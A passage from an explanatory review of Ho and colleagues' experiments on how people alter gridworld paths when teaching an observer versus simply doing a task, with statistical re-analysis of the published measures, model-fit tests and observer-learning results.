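Treating the observer's beliefs as part of the situation also makes looping consistent with the usual assumption that an expert's choices do not depend on the past. A looping teacher may make different moves on two visits to the same square, but only because the observer's beliefs have changed in between.

A pragmatic observer can use the model in reverse to infer the reward function from the teacher's moves. It has to track both its own beliefs and those a literal observer would hold at the same point, because the teacher plans each move with the literal observer's beliefs in mind. After every move, the pragmatic observer estimates how likely a teacher would have been to make it under each possible reward function, given what the literal observer would have believed at the time.

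In the 2016 rule, a low α could mean that a teacher doesn't care much about being understood, or that they care but choose carelessly. The later model separates the two, using β for how much the teacher cares and the softmax temperature for how consistently they choose the best move.

The model still requires the teacher to know exactly what the observer believes and how each move will change those beliefs. The 2018 paper acknowledges that real teachers are rarely so well informed. The model also takes a lot of computation. Beliefs can take infinitely many values, so the program rounds them to the nearest value in a finite set. Ho and colleagues present the model as a description of the problem that teachers face, and leave open how people solve it. A close match between the model and people's paths would therefore not show that people do anything like this calculation.

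### When a teacher should take a risk

The 2016 rule cannot handle squares that sometimes make the marker jump, because the player does not control where the marker lands and so cannot choose a whole path in advance. The later model averages over the possible landings and plans again from wherever the marker ends up. It lets the observer learn from results as well as choices.

Suppose that the jumpers are strong and the player jumps over an ordinary safe square, where the observer learns nothing from the choice itself. As before, a jump of two squares leaves the observer 75 per cent sure that the jumpers are strong, but if the marker travels only one square, which happens a quarter of the time, that falls to 25 per cent. The observer's belief averages 62.5 per cent, so the jump is worth making as a lesson even though it will sometimes mislead.

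When a doer tries to jump over a red square, the choice to jump is evidence of the jumpers' strength, in addition to how far the marker moves. In the earlier case, the safe way round loses six points, while jumping loses an average of 3.75 points with a strong jumper and 9.25 with a weak one. If these are the only options and λ = 1, a doer jumps about 90 per cent of the time with strong jumpers and 4 per cent of the time with weak ones. The attempt alone makes a literal observer 96 per cent sure that the jumpers are strong. If the marker then lands on red, the observer is still 89 per cent sure. An observer who looked only at how far the marker moved would be just 25 per cent sure.

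A doer with strong jumpers would usually take that risk anyway. The models of teaching differ more when the safe route loses only two points, which makes jumping a poor choice even with strong jumpers. A doer would then jump about 15 per cent of the time with strong jumpers and less than 0.1 per cent of the time with weak ones, because jumping with weak ones is a much worse mistake. An attempt is therefore still strong evidence that the jumpers are strong. The evidence is weaker if the observer allows for random moves, since a needless risk might be one of them. With a 5 per cent chance of a random choice, as in the simulations, the attempt makes the observer 87 per cent sure that the jumpers are strong. After the landing, its belief averages 88 per cent, compared with 62.5 per cent after a jump over a safe square.

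For an observer who does not think about intentions, the average is 62.5 per cent in both cases, so the red square adds nothing to the lesson and loses the teacher points. A teacher who expected such an observer would make extra safe jumps, but would take a risky one only if it was also a good way to reach the goal or the only convenient chance to show a jump.

Ho and colleagues simulated teachers who planned for each of these observers. Both kinds of teacher jumped more often than simulated doers, but only those who expected the observer to read intentions made risky jumps more often. If people in the Show condition jump more overall, they may just be giving their partner more results to look at. A rise in risky jumps would be better evidence that they expect their partner to think about why they took the risk.

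## Measuring how paths change when people teach

To compare the Do and Show conditions, researchers have to reduce each path to a few numbers. In 2016, Ho and colleagues chose measures on which their model of teaching predicts a difference: which side people enter a goal from, which colours they visit, and how often they return to a square. For the later task with jumper squares, they counted jumps. The Show group differed from the Do group in the predicted direction on all the measures, but some of the published figures contradict each other, which makes it harder to say how large the differences are.

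### The way into a goal

On the three-goal grid, the clear route to & goes up and then right, entering & from the left. The clear route to % goes left and then down, entering % from above. Ho and colleagues counted how often each person entered each goal from that side. Each person had three rounds per goal, so they got a score from 0 to 3 for & and another for %.

Recording only the last step ignores how the path began, so a zigzag such as right, up, up, right counts as a clear entry even though it starts ambiguously. This probably affected few rounds, because Ho and colleagues counted turns on the way to the third goal and found that most people turned only once.

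Participants in the Show condition averaged 1.82 clear entries out of 3, compared with 1.05 in the Do condition. Ho and colleagues tested this difference with an analysis of variance, which compares the variation between groups with the variation within them. If the conditions had no effect, a difference at least this large would arise in fewer than one in a thousand experiments (F(1, 57) = 16.17, p < .001).

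Teachers did not reliably take the clear route. A player with no preference between the routes would enter from the clear side about half the time, or 1.5 times out of 3. The Show group did so in 61 per cent of rounds, only a little more than half, while the Do group did so in 35 per cent, which is further from half. More than half of the gap between the groups therefore comes from the Do group's preference for the ambiguous side. The model of doing does not predict this preference, and Ho and colleagues do not explain it.

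People also made more clear entries to % (1.73) than to & (1.15), F(1, 57) = 4.77, p < .05, possibly because some people move sideways first out of habit, which produces the clear route to % and the ambiguous route to &. A reviewer of the version Ho and colleagues submitted asked whether the order of the rounds explained why the gap between the conditions was much smaller for % than for &. The published analysis found no significant difference between the two gaps (F(1, 57) = 0.98, p = 0.32). But the F values imply gaps of about 1.0 for one goal and 0.5 for the other, and 59 people are too few to tell whether a difference of that size is real.

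The *standardised difference*, or Cohen's d, lets us compare measures with different units. It is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much people within a group vary. A standard error is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of people, so we can calculate the standard deviation from the published standard errors, which were 0.17 in both conditions. With about 29.5 people per group, the standard deviation is 0.17 × √29.5 = 0.92. The group averages differed by 0.77, so the standardised difference is 0.77 / 0.92 = 0.83.

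One can also calculate it from the F value. With two groups, the square root of F is the t statistic, here 4.02. If the groups had 29 and 30 people,

$$d = t\sqrt{\frac{1}{n_1}+\frac{1}{n_2}} = 4.02 \times \sqrt{\frac{1}{29}+\frac{1}{30}} \approx 1.05$$

The two answers should agree. They most likely differ because the published standard errors were calculated as if each person's two scores came from two people. The figures would then be consistent if people who scored high on one goal tended to score low on the other, with a correlation of about −0.3. A habit of always moving sideways first, or always vertically first, would produce that pattern. If this explanation is right, 1.05 is the better estimate for a person's average over the six rounds.

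### Swerving towards the third goal

The model predicts no difference between the conditions for the third goal, #. But when Ho and colleagues looked at the paths, more Show participants seemed to zigzag. They then counted the rounds in which each person changed direction more than once. The average was 0.83 out of 3 in the Show condition and 0.26 in the Do condition (t(44.2) = 2.18, p = 0.03), a standardised difference of about 0.57.

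Ho and colleagues suggest that people swerved to signal that they were heading "directly" for #, since a zigzag is the closest thing to a diagonal line on the grid. This is plausible because a straight line towards # leads away from the other two goals. But the evidence is weaker than the p-value implies, because the researchers decided to run the test after seeing the pattern in the same data. Confirming the pattern would require a new sample.

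The model of doing also predicts more swerving than people showed. A player who chose evenly between the two useful moves at every step would change direction more than once in half of all rounds, or 1.5 out of 3. Both groups did this much less often, so people evidently prefer routes with a single turn even when nobody is watching. One reviewer had suspected a mismatch, guessing that the zigzag routes had a higher total probability under the model than the two tidy ones in the paper's figure.

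### Variety, colour and loops

For the coloured grid, Ho and colleagues used a separate measure for each of the model's predictions: more variety, more time on coloured squares, and looping.

They measured variety with *entropy*, which describes how evenly a person's visits to coloured squares are spread over the three colours. If a fraction p of the visits goes to each colour, the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_{\text{colours}} p \log p$$

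With base-2 logarithms, the entropy is in bits. It is 0 if all visits are to one colour, 1 if they are split equally between two colours, and about 1.58 if split equally among three.

For the second prediction, they calculated the share of visits that were to coloured squares, counting from when the player first reached one. This leaves out any white squares the player had to cross beforehand. For looping, they counted the player's returns to squares already visited.

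Suppose orange and cyan are safe. A player who only wants points might cross two white squares, three cyan squares and another white square before reaching the goal. This path has an entropy of 0 and no revisits. After the first cyan square, two of the next three squares are coloured, a share of 67 per cent. A teacher might instead step on two orange squares and a cyan one, go back to the second orange square, return to the same cyan square, and cross two more cyan squares to the goal. The teacher visits orange squares three times and cyan squares four times, so the entropy is 0.99 bits. The share of coloured squares is 100 per cent, and the path has two revisits.

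Average entropy was 0.50 in the Show condition and 0.39 in the Do condition (t(54.9) = −3.27, p < .01). The share of coloured squares was 87 per cent in Show and 82 per cent in Do (t(55.6) = −3.14, p < .01). Reviewers pointed out that these two percentages were swapped in the submitted version of the paper. Revisits averaged 1.38 in Show and 0.10 in Do (t(28.3) = −2.82, p < .01). The t values are negative because Ho and colleagues subtracted the Show average from the Do average.

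Revisits show the clearest contrast between showing and doing, because people who were only doing the task almost never returned to a square. In *Effectively Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations*, Ho and colleagues describe a round in which only orange was dangerous and one Show participant repeated particular steps in a particular order, as if to emphasise them. However, the count includes every return to any square, so it could also rise when a player pressed the wrong key and corrected the mistake. Aimless wandering could also raise both entropy and revisits.

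### Figures that do not match

The published figures for revisits cannot all be correct. A t statistic is the difference between two averages divided by its standard error, which combines the standard errors of the two groups. Ho and colleagues give these as 0.22 for the Show condition and 0.03 for the Do condition, so

$$t = \frac{1.38-0.10}{\sqrt{0.22^2+0.03^2}} = \frac{1.28}{0.222} \approx 5.8$$

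Rounding could change this number to anything between about 5.6 and 6.0, but not to 2.82. The published version, in the proceedings of the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, has the same figures.

The degrees of freedom, the number in brackets after t, help to identify the error. A fractional value usually means that the researchers used Welch's t-test, which allows one group to vary more than the other. For two groups of 29, the degrees of freedom are 56 if both groups vary equally, and close to 28 if nearly all the variation is in one group. The printed standard errors would give about 29.0, but the published figure is 28.3. A Show standard error of about 0.45 would give both the published t value and the published degrees of freedom, allowing for rounding. The printed standard error of 0.22 is therefore probably wrong, and the published test is probably right.

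This correction halves the estimated effect, from a standardised difference of 1.5 to 0.74. The corrected standard deviation in the Show condition, calculated from a standard error of 0.45, is about 2.4 revisits, well above the average of 1.38. Since nobody can make fewer than zero revisits, a spread that wide means that a minority of participants looped a great deal while many looped little or not at all.

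The test on points won contains a smaller error. Ho and colleagues report t(46.2) = .026 and p = 0.80, but a t value of .026 would give a p-value of 0.98. A t value of 0.26 would give 0.80, so the decimal point is probably in the wrong place. Neither value is evidence of a difference between the groups. But the sample is too small to show that the groups earned the same number of points. With t = 0.26, the data would still be compatible with a true difference of half a standard deviation in either direction.

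### The later analysis of the same paths

In *Communication in Action*, Ho and colleagues reanalysed the paths of the same 58 people using mixed-effects regression. This method estimates the difference between conditions while giving each participant and each reward function its own baseline. It therefore accounts for repeated rounds from the same person and for reward functions that lead everyone to visit more coloured squares.

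The Show group again had a higher share of coloured squares (β = 2.59, standard error 0.47, p < .0001) and higher entropy (β = 0.16). The coefficient for the share is on a logarithmic scale, so the odds that a visited square was coloured were about 13 times (e^2.59) as high in the Show condition, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 5 to 34.

A thirteenfold rise in the odds is far larger than the earlier averages suggest. A share of 82 per cent means odds of about 4.6 to 1, and 87 per cent means about 6.7 to 1, an increase of less than 50 per cent. If the odds had risen thirteenfold from 82 per cent, the Show group would have spent 98 per cent of its visits on coloured squares.

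The old and new figures differ partly because the later analysis uses the whole path. A player who keeps to white squares throughout has a share of zero under the new definition, but has no score under the old one, which starts at the first coloured square. The regression also estimates the change for a typical person playing a typical reward function, which can be much larger than the change in the group averages when people differ widely. The old figures are easier to interpret as a description of what the groups did, but the new analysis gives stronger evidence that the difference was not due to chance.

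### When there is something to show

Both analyses average over eight reward functions, but a teacher cannot use the same methods in all of them. For example, a detour over a coloured square is useful only if the colour is safe.

| Safe colours | Reward functions | What a teacher can add | Highest entropy without touching a dangerous square |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | Pass up coloured squares that would have been convenient | No coloured squares visited |
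| One | 3 | Step on the safe colour where white would do | 0 bits |
| Two | 3 | Visit both safe colours | 1 bit |
| Three | 1 | Visit all three colours | 1.58 bits |

When every colour is dangerous, a player who only wants points already avoids them all. A teacher can do little more than walk past coloured squares that would have made a good shortcut, so the two groups should take similar paths. With one safe colour, a teacher can spend more time on it, which raises the share of coloured squares in the path but not the variety of colours, measured by entropy. A teacher needs two or three safe colours to increase the variety without losing points.

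The entropy measure can therefore detect teaching only in the four rounds, out of eight, that had more than one safe colour to visit. If the groups did not differ in the other four rounds, the average difference of 0.11 across all eight would come from an average difference of 0.22 in the rounds with more than one safe colour.

In *Communication in Action*, Ho and colleagues simulated 100 doers and 100 teachers for each reward function. The teachers generally had a higher share of coloured squares and higher entropy, but the size of the difference again depended on which colours were safe. According to the paper, people also added variety on the particular rounds where the model predicted it.

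Entropy does not capture everything teachers do, though. When Ho and colleagues fitted their later model to each reward function separately, they needed its teaching part to explain the Show paths for seven of the eight functions, but the Do paths for only one. At least three of those seven functions must have had no more than one safe colour, so people changed their paths even where they could not usefully add variety.

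Neither paper specifies which type of logarithm it used for the entropy figures in the table, but the 2016 figures seem to be in bits. Someone who always divided their visits equally among the safe colours would average 0.57 bits over the eight reward functions, or 0.40 with natural logarithms. The Show average of 0.50 is below the limit for bits but above the limit for natural logarithms.

However, the difference between the groups grew from 0.11 to 0.16 in the later analysis, and switching from natural logarithms to bits would produce almost exactly that change. This explanation works only if participants stepped on dangerous colours fairly often or Ho and colleagues counted visits differently in 2016. Other researchers could check this because the data and code for the later paper are online.

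### Jumps and risky jumps

For the jumper task, Ho and colleagues counted a move as a jump if it could carry the marker two squares, and classified a jump as risky if it could land on a red square. A rise in risky jumps, unlike a rise in jumps overall, would suggest that demonstrators relied on the partner to think about the reasons for their moves.

Show participants made 0.71 more jumps per round than Do participants (standard error 0.14, p < .0001), with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 0.4 to 1.0. Their jumps were also more likely to be risky (β = 0.98, standard error 0.24, p < .0001). The odds ratio is e^0.98, or about 2.7, with a confidence interval of 1.7 to 4.3. For example, if 20 per cent of a Do participant's jumps were risky, about 40 per cent of a comparable Show participant's jumps would be.

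The risk measure is the share of jumps that were risky, so the Show group did not score higher just by jumping more often. Adding only safe jumps would have lowered their score. The result is in the same direction as for the simulated teachers who expected their observer to reason about intentions.

Extra steps and red squares lose points, so the results also suggest that people will give up points to teach. But the definition of a risky jump is broad. It covers both a strong jumper that will probably carry the marker safely over a red square and a weak one that will probably drop the marker on it, although using the weak one is much worse for the player. The odds ratio therefore does not show how many points people were prepared to risk.

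### Comparing the sizes of the differences

For the coloured grid, the formula used earlier gives d = t × √(1/29 + 1/29), or about 0.263 times t. The standardised difference is 3.27 × 0.263 = 0.86 for entropy, 0.82 for the share of coloured squares, and 0.74 for revisits. Using the published averages and standard errors instead gives 0.68 for entropy and 0.93 for the share, but those inputs have only one or two significant digits. For the number of jumps, the t-value formula gives 5.22 × √(1/41 + 1/39) = 1.17. This is approximate because the t value comes from a mixed-effects regression rather than a simple comparison of two groups.

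| Measure | Do | Show | Standardised difference | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear entries, out of 3 | 1.05 | 1.82 | 1.05 | 0.5 to 1.6 |
| Swerves towards #, out of 3 | 0.26 | 0.83 | 0.57 | 0.1 to 1.1 |
| Entropy of colours visited | 0.39 | 0.50 | 0.86 | 0.3 to 1.4 |
| Share of coloured squares | 0.82 | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.3 to 1.4 |
| Revisits | 0.10 | 1.38 | 0.74 | 0.2 to 1.3 |
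| Jumps per round | – | 0.71 more | 1.17 | 0.7 to 1.6 |

Most of these differences are large by the usual conventions, but the groups overlap considerably. If entropy follows a bell curve in both groups, a randomly chosen Show participant will have higher average entropy than a randomly chosen Do participant about 73 per cent of the time. The standardised difference is a poor summary for revisits because a few people made many of them.

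The figures are each person's average over six rounds for clear entries, eight on the coloured grid and sixteen in the jumper task. Averages over more rounds are more reliable, which may partly explain why the number of jumps in the jumper task has the largest standardised difference. An observer who sees only one demonstration will find it harder to tell a teacher from a doer than the table suggests.

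The three main results for the coloured grid are also not independent, since they come from the same paths. A teacher who steps back and forth between orange and cyan squares raises the entropy, the share of coloured squares and the number of revisits.

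## Checking that the detours are signals and not noise

People who simply move more erratically might also visit more colours, return to more squares and make more jumps. One reviewer of the version Ho and colleagues submitted in 2016 asked whether the rise in entropy meant only that behaviour had become more random. They suggested a stricter comparison, with an ordinary planner whose choices were noisier in the Show condition.

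The Show instructions gave people a second aim to think about, which could have made them less consistent, so it is reasonable to ask whether their detours were just noise. Noise and teaching should produce different detours, however. Noise, modelled as a higher softmax temperature, makes inferior moves more likely in general, but two equally bad moves stay equally likely. A teacher favours the detours from which the observer can learn something.

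Suppose a player leaves the shortest route ten times, and each time could step onto a safe orange square or a white square that is equally far out of the way. A noisy planner would pick orange about five times, so nine orange steps out of ten would be hard to explain as noise. Real grids rarely offer such evenly matched choices, so researchers build complete models of a noisy planner and of a player who is signaling, and compare how well each predicts people's moves.

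### The first comparison

In 2016, Ho and colleagues fitted an ordinary planner and their path-choosing model of teaching to the coloured-grid data, separately for each reward function and condition. The planner fitted the Do paths better, and the teaching model fitted the Show paths better. The planner's temperature could rise to make its paths more random if that improved the fit. Ho and colleagues concluded that showing "is not simply random behavior".

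The teaching model had four adjustable numbers to the planner's one, and extra adjustable numbers usually help a model fit. But if flexibility were the whole explanation, the teaching model should have fit better in the Do condition too. A greater weakness is that Ho and colleagues chose the settings that gave the best median fit across participants, so we learn little about people whose paths were unusual.

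Another reviewer thought that neither model fitted well, because most of the probabilities in the submitted table were very small. But a path can have a small probability even when a model predicts well. If a model gave each of ten moves an 80 per cent chance, the whole path would have a probability of only 11 per cent. The reviewer also noted that the overall difference between the Show and Do conditions in that table was only about 0.02, and the paper included no test of whether chance could explain it.

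### Switching off the teaching part

The later model, which plans one move at a time, allows a formal test because it contains the ordinary planner as a special case. If the weight on teaching is zero, or if the observer learns nothing from the player's choices, the teacher becomes a doer. Statisticians call two models *nested* when one is a restricted version of the other. The larger model can never fit worse, so a *likelihood-ratio test* checks whether it fits better by more than chance would produce. The test statistic is

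$$\Lambda = 2\,(\ln L_{\text{larger}} - \ln L_{\text{restricted}})$$

where each L is the probability that the model, with its best settings, gives to the moves people made. If the restricted model is correct, Λ roughly follows a chi-squared distribution, whose average equals the number of extra parameters (its degrees of freedom).

In the example with ten detours, the restricted model gives orange a probability of one-half each time. The larger model adds one parameter, the player's preference for orange. With nine orange steps, the best-fitting value of that preference is 0.9 and Λ is 7.4, well above the usual threshold of 3.84. With six orange steps, Λ is only 0.4, so the noisy planner remains a good explanation.

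In *Effectively Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations*, Ho and colleagues ran this test separately for each reward function. They removed teaching from the model by having the observer assume that the doer acts almost completely at random, so that no move is informative. The test rejected the ordinary planner for seven of the eight reward functions in the Show condition and one of the eight in the Do condition. The one rejection in Do could easily be a false alarm, since eight independent tests at the 5 per cent level produce at least one about a third of the time.

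These tests used little data, because each person contributed only one path per reward function. Ho and colleagues also counted one extra parameter for each of the 29 people in a group, although they varied two that matter only when the model includes teaching. Counting both would raise the significance threshold from about 43 to about 77. They report only that every significant statistic exceeded 42.5, so some of the seven rejections might not hold at the higher threshold.

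*Communication in Action* has a better test, because Ho and colleagues fitted each person's rounds together. The full model has three extra parameters per person according to the main text, but four according to the supplement. Four seems right, since it has seven parameters and the ordinary planner uses three of them. The table gives the p-values for both counts, recalculated from the published statistics.

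| Task and condition | Λ for the group | Average per person | p with three extra parameters | p with four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured grid, Do | 100.78 | 3.5 | .15 | .84 |
| Coloured grid, Show | 391.60 | 13.5 | below .0001 | below .0001 |
| Jumpers, Do | 174.27 | 4.5 | .0005 | .15 |
| Jumpers, Show | 1,328.24 | 32.4 | below .0001 | below .0001 |

On the coloured grid, the teaching part improves the fit greatly for the Show group, but no more than chance would for the Do group. The jumper task looks less clear-cut, because the teaching model also fits the Do paths significantly better with three extra parameters (117 degrees of freedom for the group). Ho and colleagues report a p-value below .0001 for this result, although it works out to about .0005 from their figures. With four extra parameters, the result is no longer significant.

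Neither count is exact. Once teaching is switched off, the other numbers that describe the observer have no effect on the player's moves, and the standard theory behind the test does not cover this case. Ho and colleagues therefore also used a permutation test, which does not depend on the number of parameters. They shuffled the Do and Show labels on the participants' Λ values 10,000 times and recalculated the difference between the group averages each time. In both tasks, no shuffle produced a difference as large as the real one (p < .0001).

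The permutation test shows that the groups differ, but Λ could be higher in the Show group partly because its paths were longer. If the ordinary planner model predicts everyone's routes slightly wrong, for example because people prefer routes with a single turn, a longer path gives the larger model more chances to fit better. Researchers could check this by simulating ordinary planners noisy enough to produce paths as long as the Show participants' and fitting both models to the simulated data. If the average Λ stayed near 4, neither noise nor path length could explain an average of 13.5.

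### What the fitted numbers show

The fits also estimate how noisy each person was after allowing for teaching. Ho and colleagues give these averages:

| Estimate | Coloured grid, Do | Coloured grid, Show | Jumpers, Do | Jumpers, Show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on teaching (β) | 2.55 | 5.31 | 1.49 | 5.68 |
| Chance of a random move | .04 | .05 | .03 | .18 |
| Softmax temperature | 0.15 | 0.22 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
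| Temperature of the doer the observer imagines | 2.20 | 1.64 | 0.83 | 1.11 |

On the coloured grid, the Show group was hardly noisier than the Do group, which answers the reviewer fairly directly. In the jumper task, however, the estimated chance of a random move was six times as high in the Show group as in the Do group. Some people may have been more erratic there. They may also have done something systematic that the model does not describe, such as jumping far more often than was worthwhile, which the fit would count as randomness. Noise alone is still a poor explanation, because the ordinary planner fitted much worse than the teaching model even when it could make up to 48 per cent of its moves at random.

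The weight on teaching was higher in Show in both tasks (p < .05 on the coloured grid and p < .0001 with jumpers). Ho and colleagues report a Wilcoxon signed-ranks test, but that test needs paired observations and these were separate groups, so they probably mean the rank-sum test. With a weight of 5.31, a demonstrator on the coloured grid would value taking the observer from complete uncertainty to certainty at about 4.6 points, roughly half the reward for reaching the goal.

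People in the Do condition had nobody to teach, yet their average weight was well above zero. This is weak evidence that people teach without being asked. The fitting procedure did not allow negative weights, so errors in the individual estimates can only push the average up. And if a person's best-fitting observer learns almost nothing from their moves, almost any weight fits equally well. The difference between the conditions is therefore more informative than either average.

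The last row of the table helps explain looping. The fitted Show temperature on the coloured grid was 1.64, compared with 0.05 in the simulations for *Communication in Action*. At the higher temperature, one informative step would leave the observer only about 69 per cent sure that a colour was safe, so a teacher would have good reason to repeat the step.

Ho and colleagues also found that Show participants with a higher weight on teaching tended to have an observer who could learn more from each move (r = .50, p < .01), while the correlation in the Do group was not significant (r = .27, p = .16). They interpret this as a link between wanting to inform and thinking about how the observer learns. However, with 29 people per group, the two correlations do not differ significantly (p ≈ .33).

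### Some demonstrators did not teach

Λ varied widely between people. On the coloured grid, the Show group had an average Λ of 13.50 and a standard deviation of 8.78, so the teaching part of the model must have improved the fit much more or much less than average for many people. The Do group's standard deviation was 4.63, also more than chance would produce, so a few Do participants may have moved rather like teachers.

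Milli and Dragan sorted people by whether the doing model or the teaching model predicted their paths better. The doing model was better for 89.7 per cent of the Do participants, but the teaching model was better for only 70.0 per cent of the Show participants. (The second figure matches 21 people out of 30, although Ho and colleagues analysed 29.) Milli and Dragan used the same settings for everyone, so neither model could gain from being fitted to individuals, but someone who taught in a milder or more exaggerated way than the settings assumed could be misclassified.

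They then mixed the two models. A simulated person chose each move from the teaching model with a fixed probability, and otherwise from the doing model. A probability of 0.5 best fit the Show group as a whole. That could mean everyone mixed teaching with ordinary play, or that some people mostly taught while others mostly did not. The individual estimates were "somewhat bimodal", which favours the second possibility.

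Even a mixture with only 1 per cent of one model fitted far better than either model alone, probably because a model of a nearly perfect player assigns very low probability to mistakes. With the doing temperature of 0.08 that Milli and Dragan took from the 2018 paper, the odds against choosing a move that is one point worse than the alternative are about 270,000 to 1. A single slip can therefore make the model fit a whole path badly, unless the other model in the mixture makes that slip more likely.

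Ho and colleagues modelled an observer who does not know whether the demonstrator is trying to inform. The model's final probability that the demonstrator was trying to inform was about 9 percentage points higher for Show paths than for Do paths on the coloured grid, and 17 points higher in the jumper task. These differences are statistically reliable, and purely random detours would be unlikely to produce them. But they are small enough that one path will often leave the observer unsure.

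### Risky jumps and an observer who cannot read intentions

The jumper task can test more specifically what demonstrators think their observer can do. A risky jump over a red square is a good lesson only if the observer considers why the player took the risk. *Risky Behavior Implies Privileged Information* (Richardson and Jara-Ettinger, 2019) describes the same logic. An action may be high-risk for an ignorant person but low-risk for a well-informed one, so an observer who sees someone accept the risk may infer that the person knows something.

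Ho and colleagues call an observer who cannot read intentions "lesioned". This observer updates beliefs like the literal observer but ignores how likely a doer would be to choose the move, so it learns only from where the marker lands. In the simulations, teachers made risky jumps more often than doers only when the teachers planned for the full literal observer.

People in the Show condition also made a larger share of risky jumps, but that alone does not rule out that they were playing more randomly. Doers usually avoid risky jumps when the jumpers are weak, so a more erratic player would make more of them by mistake. Randomness should add risky jumps with both strong and weak jumpers, while teaching should add them mainly with strong ones, because trying to clear a red square with a weak jumper would suggest to the observer that the jumper was strong.

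Ho and colleagues used the simulations to predict how often people's jumps would be risky on each grid with each type of jumper. They compared a regression that used only the predictions for the lesioned observer with one that added the predictions for the full observer. They conclude that planning for the full observer uniquely predicts people's behavior. This is stronger evidence than the overall rise in risky jumps, because the explanation has to match the pattern across grids. It is evidence against both noise and the possibility that teachers only want to show their partner more landings.

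### Simple rules and the effect of an audience

All these comparisons test belief-directed planning against only a few alternatives, and people may have used a method that was not among them. Someone who followed the rule "touch every safe colour" would leave paths much like those of a belief-directed planner, without working out what the observer believed after each step. The teaching model would still fit that person far better than the ordinary planner would. A rule could also produce risky jumps. Someone who wants to show that a jumper is strong might jump over a red square because that is the obvious use of a strong jumper, much as someone might show that a knife is sharp by cutting something with it.

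Another possible explanation for the loops is that demonstrators step back and forth just to signal that they are showing something. In experiments reported in *People infer communicative action through an expectation for efficient communication*, participants tended to see a movement as communicative when no goal in the surroundings could explain it. *Expectation violations as an effective alternative to complex mentalizing in novel communication* similarly proposes that senders can do something unexpected instead of reasoning in detail about the receiver's mind.

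Other teaching experiments give some support to both sides. In *What Do You Think I Think?* (2026), people taught simulated learners by placing cards. Their choices were more informative when the learner's feedback accounted for the teacher's mistaken beliefs about what the learner knew, so they did respond to the learner. But deliberation time and session length did not differ reliably between learners, which suggested that many people had found one strategy that was good enough for every learner.

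Being watched is also hard to rule out as a cause. It would not by itself explain why people visited safe colours in particular, but it might make them bolder, so that they took risky jumps more often. The model fits cannot separate the two effects, because people in the Show condition were both teaching and being watched.

### Tests that could separate the explanations

Researchers could do some of this checking without new participants by using the existing paths to count returns to safe colours, dangerous colours and white squares separately. Loops meant to signal an intention to communicate would work on white squares too, while loops meant to teach should be concentrated on safe colours.

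Researchers could also test simple rules as competing models of the same paths. *Do Large Language Models Mentalize When They Teach?* (2026) provides a template, using a set of models from an earlier study of human teachers. Some of the models infer what the learner knows, some follow features of the task, and others treat teaching as a puzzle with no learner. For the coloured grid, researchers could add a model of a player who gets a fixed bonus the first time they touch each safe colour. If that model predicted new Show paths as well as the belief-directed planner did, there would be little reason to think people do the more complicated calculation.

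New experiments could change what the partner knows while keeping the partner present. *Communicative knowledge pervasively influences sensorimotor computations* used a comparable design for pointing. The researchers kept an addressee and an onlooker present throughout, and compared movements that informed the addressee with movements that worked like pressing a button. On the coloured grid, demonstrators could read on the screen before each round that their partner already knows orange is safe. A belief-directed planner would then stop making detours to orange, but someone following the rule or reacting to an audience would have no reason to stop.

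Another test could use a grid in which every route to the goal crosses a single row of orange squares. A doer would cross the row even if orange were dangerous, losing two points to win ten, so the observer would learn almost nothing from the crossing. A person who only wanted to touch every safe colour could carry on to the goal after crossing. A belief-directed planner would look for another orange square to step on, in a place where a white one would have been just as convenient.

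In the jumper task, researchers could hide the red squares from the partner and tell the demonstrator they were hidden. The partner would still see how far the marker moved, but could not tell a risky jump from a safe one. Demonstrators who rely on the partner to read their intentions should make fewer risky jumps, while those who are erratic, showing off or following a rule about red squares should make as many as before.

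## Testing whether human observers learn more

A detour that would inform an ideal observer may not inform a real person, who could mistake it for indecision. Ho and colleagues therefore showed the recorded paths to new groups of people and asked what they had learned. They did this for the coloured grid and the jumper task, but not for the three-goal grid, where anyone who watches to the end sees the answer.

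Both experiments have a two-by-two design. Each path came from either a Do or a Show demonstrator. The researchers told some of each path's observers that the demonstrator was trying to inform them, and told the others nothing about the demonstrator's purpose. Comparing Do paths with Show paths measures how much a teacher's choice of path helps observers, and comparing the two groups of observers measures how much it helps them to know they are being taught.

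Observers who received the instruction with a Do path were misled, because their demonstrator was not trying to teach. This condition recreates the mistake from the lawn example, in which a pragmatic observer watches a doer and becomes too sure that the grass is forbidden.

### Three colours from one path

The coloured-grid experiment used all 464 paths from the test phase, eight from each of the 58 demonstrators. The 2018 paper reported it first. Ho and colleagues published it again as Experiment 1b of *Communication in Action* (*Journal of Experimental Psychology: General*, 2021), so the two papers describe the same set of observers.

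Two people watched each path under each instruction, for a total of 1,856 observers. Each saw an animation of one path, judged whether orange, purple and cyan were safe or dangerous, and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. They earned 10 cents plus a bonus that started at 15 cents and rose or fell by 5 cents with each answer. Those who received the instruction also read that their partner knew they were watching and "is trying to show you which colors are safe and dangerous".

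Observers were more accurate after Show paths than after Do paths (β = 0.40, standard error 0.11, p < .001). The instruction also helped, but less (β = 0.13, standard error 0.07, p < .05). Ho and colleagues describe these effects as increasing accuracy by 1.5 times and 1.14 times. That cannot be literally true, because a 1.5-fold increase would put an observer who is right 75 per cent of the time above 100 per cent.

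The multipliers apply to the *odds* of a correct answer, the number of right answers for each wrong one. The coefficients come from a logistic regression, which measures effects on the logarithm of the odds, so a coefficient of 0.40 multiplies the odds by e^0.40, or about 1.5. An observer who is right 75 per cent of the time has odds of 3 to 1. Multiplying by 1.5 gives 4.5 to 1, and

$$\frac{4.5}{4.5+1} \approx 0.82$$

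so accuracy rises from 75 to 82 per cent. The same calculation with 1.14 gives 77 per cent. The gain in percentage points depends on the starting accuracy. Odds that are 1.5 times as high would take an observer from 50 to 60 per cent, but from 90 to only 93.

Ho and colleagues show the average accuracies only in a chart, with an axis that starts at 60 per cent. The overall average can be estimated from the standard error of the odds ratio, which, for a given number of judgments, is larger when nearly all of them are correct. With 5,568 judgments, and allowing for some reward functions being harder than others, the published figures imply an average of roughly 70 to 77 per cent. Starting from 75 per cent is therefore realistic, and the Show paths probably led to about seven more correct answers in every hundred.

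A small gain on each colour becomes a larger gain when an observer needs to know all three. If errors on different colours were independent, an observer who was right 75 per cent of the time on each colour would get the whole reward function right 42 per cent of the time. At 82 per cent per colour, that rises to 55 per cent.

### Some demonstrators and colours were easier to learn from

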